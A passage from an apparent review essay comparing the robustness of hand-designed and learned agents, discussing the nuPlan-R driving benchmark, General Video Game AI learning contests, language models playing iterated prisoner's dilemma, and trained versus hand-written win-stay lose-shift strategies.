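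Two learned planners overtook PDM-Closed on the hard scenarios, but PDM-Closed still led on the random ones. Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners had benefited from simplified traffic and that the new benchmark is fairer. They also write that learned planners improve in the new traffic, but RasterModel got slightly worse on both sets of scenarios.

Some of the learned planners' improvement in *nuPlan-R* is probably also a return to familiar conditions. The replay in the last row follows the human driver's path regardless of what the other cars do, yet it gained 17 to 18 points when the traffic changed. The new traffic must therefore fit the recorded drive much better than IDM traffic does, which helps any planner that imitates recorded drives. *CaRL* reports a similar difference for Diffusion Planner, which scored 90 in recorded traffic, the kind it had trained with, and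 83 among IDM cars.

The new traffic still resembles real traffic more closely than IDM does by most of Peng and colleagues' measures. On a measure of how varied the cars' paths are, it scored 0.987, compared with 0.988 for the recordings and 0.841 for IDM. However, they took these measurements with a diffusion planner driving the test car, and they cite the same work for that planner as for Diffusion-Planner, which then came first on the hard scenarios. Repeating the measurements with several different planners would show whether the traffic's realism depends on which planner drives the test car.

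### Game programs with and without a simulator

PDM-Closed depends on a forecast of what other cars will do, and some game-playing programs depend even more heavily on forecasts. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes contests in which programs play games their developers haven't seen. Programs in the planning contests can use a forward model, which lets them copy the current state of the game and try out actions before choosing one. Programs in the learning contests have no forward model and must learn from playing.

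For the 2018 learning contest, the organisers also ran OLETS, a hand-designed planner with a forward model, and DQN, a network that learns to estimate the value of each action. Entrants could train on two levels of each game and were scored on three others.

| Program | Game 1, level 3 | Game 1, level 4 | Game 1, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (learned) | 61.5 | −1 | 0.3 |
| OLETS (planner) | 41.7 | 48.6 | 3.1 |
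| Random moves | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Level 3 closely resembled one of the training levels, and DQN beat the planner there. On level 4, DQN did worse than choosing moves at random. The organisers couldn't run DQN on another of the three games because the screen size varied between levels.

OLETS didn't have to generalise in the same sense, since it could use the forward model to predict the results of its actions on every new level. Corrupting the forward model in a test would probably reverse the advantage, because OLETS would choose moves based on false predictions, while DQN, which doesn't use the model, would play as before.

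Unreliable actions, by contrast, would sometimes leave both programs in a different position from the one their chosen action should have produced. OLETS could search again from there, while DQN would have to rely on what it had learned about such positions in training. A single robustness figure for either program would hide these differences.

### Language models against classic strategies

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models against 240 classic prisoner's dilemma strategies. The prompt named the game, explained the payoffs and gave the model the history of earlier rounds. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending each round, and each pairing played 20 matches. They report that the models did at least as well as the best classic strategies.

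Part of this comparison uses the number of wins, which is a poor way to compare a model with tit-for-tat because tit-for-tat can't win a match. The models also started with more information than most hand-written entries, since their training data very probably included text about the prisoner's dilemma, and perhaps about Axelrod's tournaments.

In the robustness test, the opponent switched strategies partway through a match. Singh and colleagues report that the best model needed an average of 3.7 rounds to adapt, compared with 5.4 for ten human players. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that the models adapted more slowly than people.

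Their measure of adaptation is hard to interpret. It counts the rounds a player needs to "recover" after the switch, and they say that when a cooperative opponent began to defect, the models' cooperation rate dropped and then slowly rose again. But against an opponent that always defects, returning to cooperation lowers a player's score from 1 point a round to 0. If the opponent changed from constant cooperation to constant defection, tit-for-tat would start defecting after a single round, faster than either the models or the people.

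The payoffs don't seem to fit the cooperation rates either. Against opponents that didn't switch, the model cooperated in 81.4% of rounds and supposedly earned 4.25 points a round. A player can earn at most 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so its average could not have exceeded

$$0.814 \times 3 + 0.186 \times 5 \approx 3.37.$$

At least one of the two figures is wrong unless they cover different rounds. The paper also doesn't name the models it tested, so nobody can repeat the experiment with the same models or judge how far the results apply to current ones.

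Changing the payoffs would have been a more informative test, because a model given the payoffs in its prompt can respond to new ones immediately, while tit-for-tat plays the same way whatever the payoffs are. The model might still respond badly, particularly if it had learned from its training text that tit-for-tat is the right way to play.

### Separating origin from information

None of these studies shows that hand-designed or learned agents are more robust in general. They don't isolate the effect of designing an agent by hand rather than training it, although one pair of strategies in Harper and colleagues' tournaments comes close. Win-stay lose-shift is hand-written and depends only on the last round, so four probabilities of cooperating describe it completely. Harper and colleagues trained another strategy of the same form. The trained strategy always cooperates after mutual cooperation,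 never after exploiting a cooperator, 52% of the time after being exploited, and 12% of the time after mutual defection.

The trained version averaged 2.901 points a round without noise, more than any hand-written strategy, including those with much longer memories. The two versions use the same information and have the same number of parameters, so neither factor can explain the difference in their scores. But training had fitted its four parameters to a pool of opponents much like the one in the tournament. With 5% noise, neither version reached the top 15.

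A perturbation mainly harms agents that use the information it corrupts or lack the information they need to respond. Sensor noise can't affect a controller that ignores the sensor, but such a controller can't correct for a push either. A planner with a forward model can cope with a new level as long as the model is right.

Whether an agent was hand-designed or learned still matters indirectly, because it affects which information the agent uses. People tend to write rules with few inputs and leave out situations they didn't think of, such as a parked car that blocks the lane. Training can make an agent depend on any input that was useful or merely harmless in training, as SAC did with a sensor it didn't need. These are only tendencies, and developers can counter them by adding a rule for changing lanes in the first case or noise to the training in the second.

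To isolate the effect of being hand-designed or learned, a researcher would have to give both agents the same inputs, outputs and practice. In the walking test, for example, the researcher could train a large network whose only input is the time. Sensor noise would not affect the network or the oscillators, so the sensors could not explain any remaining difference between them under pushes or on the real robot.
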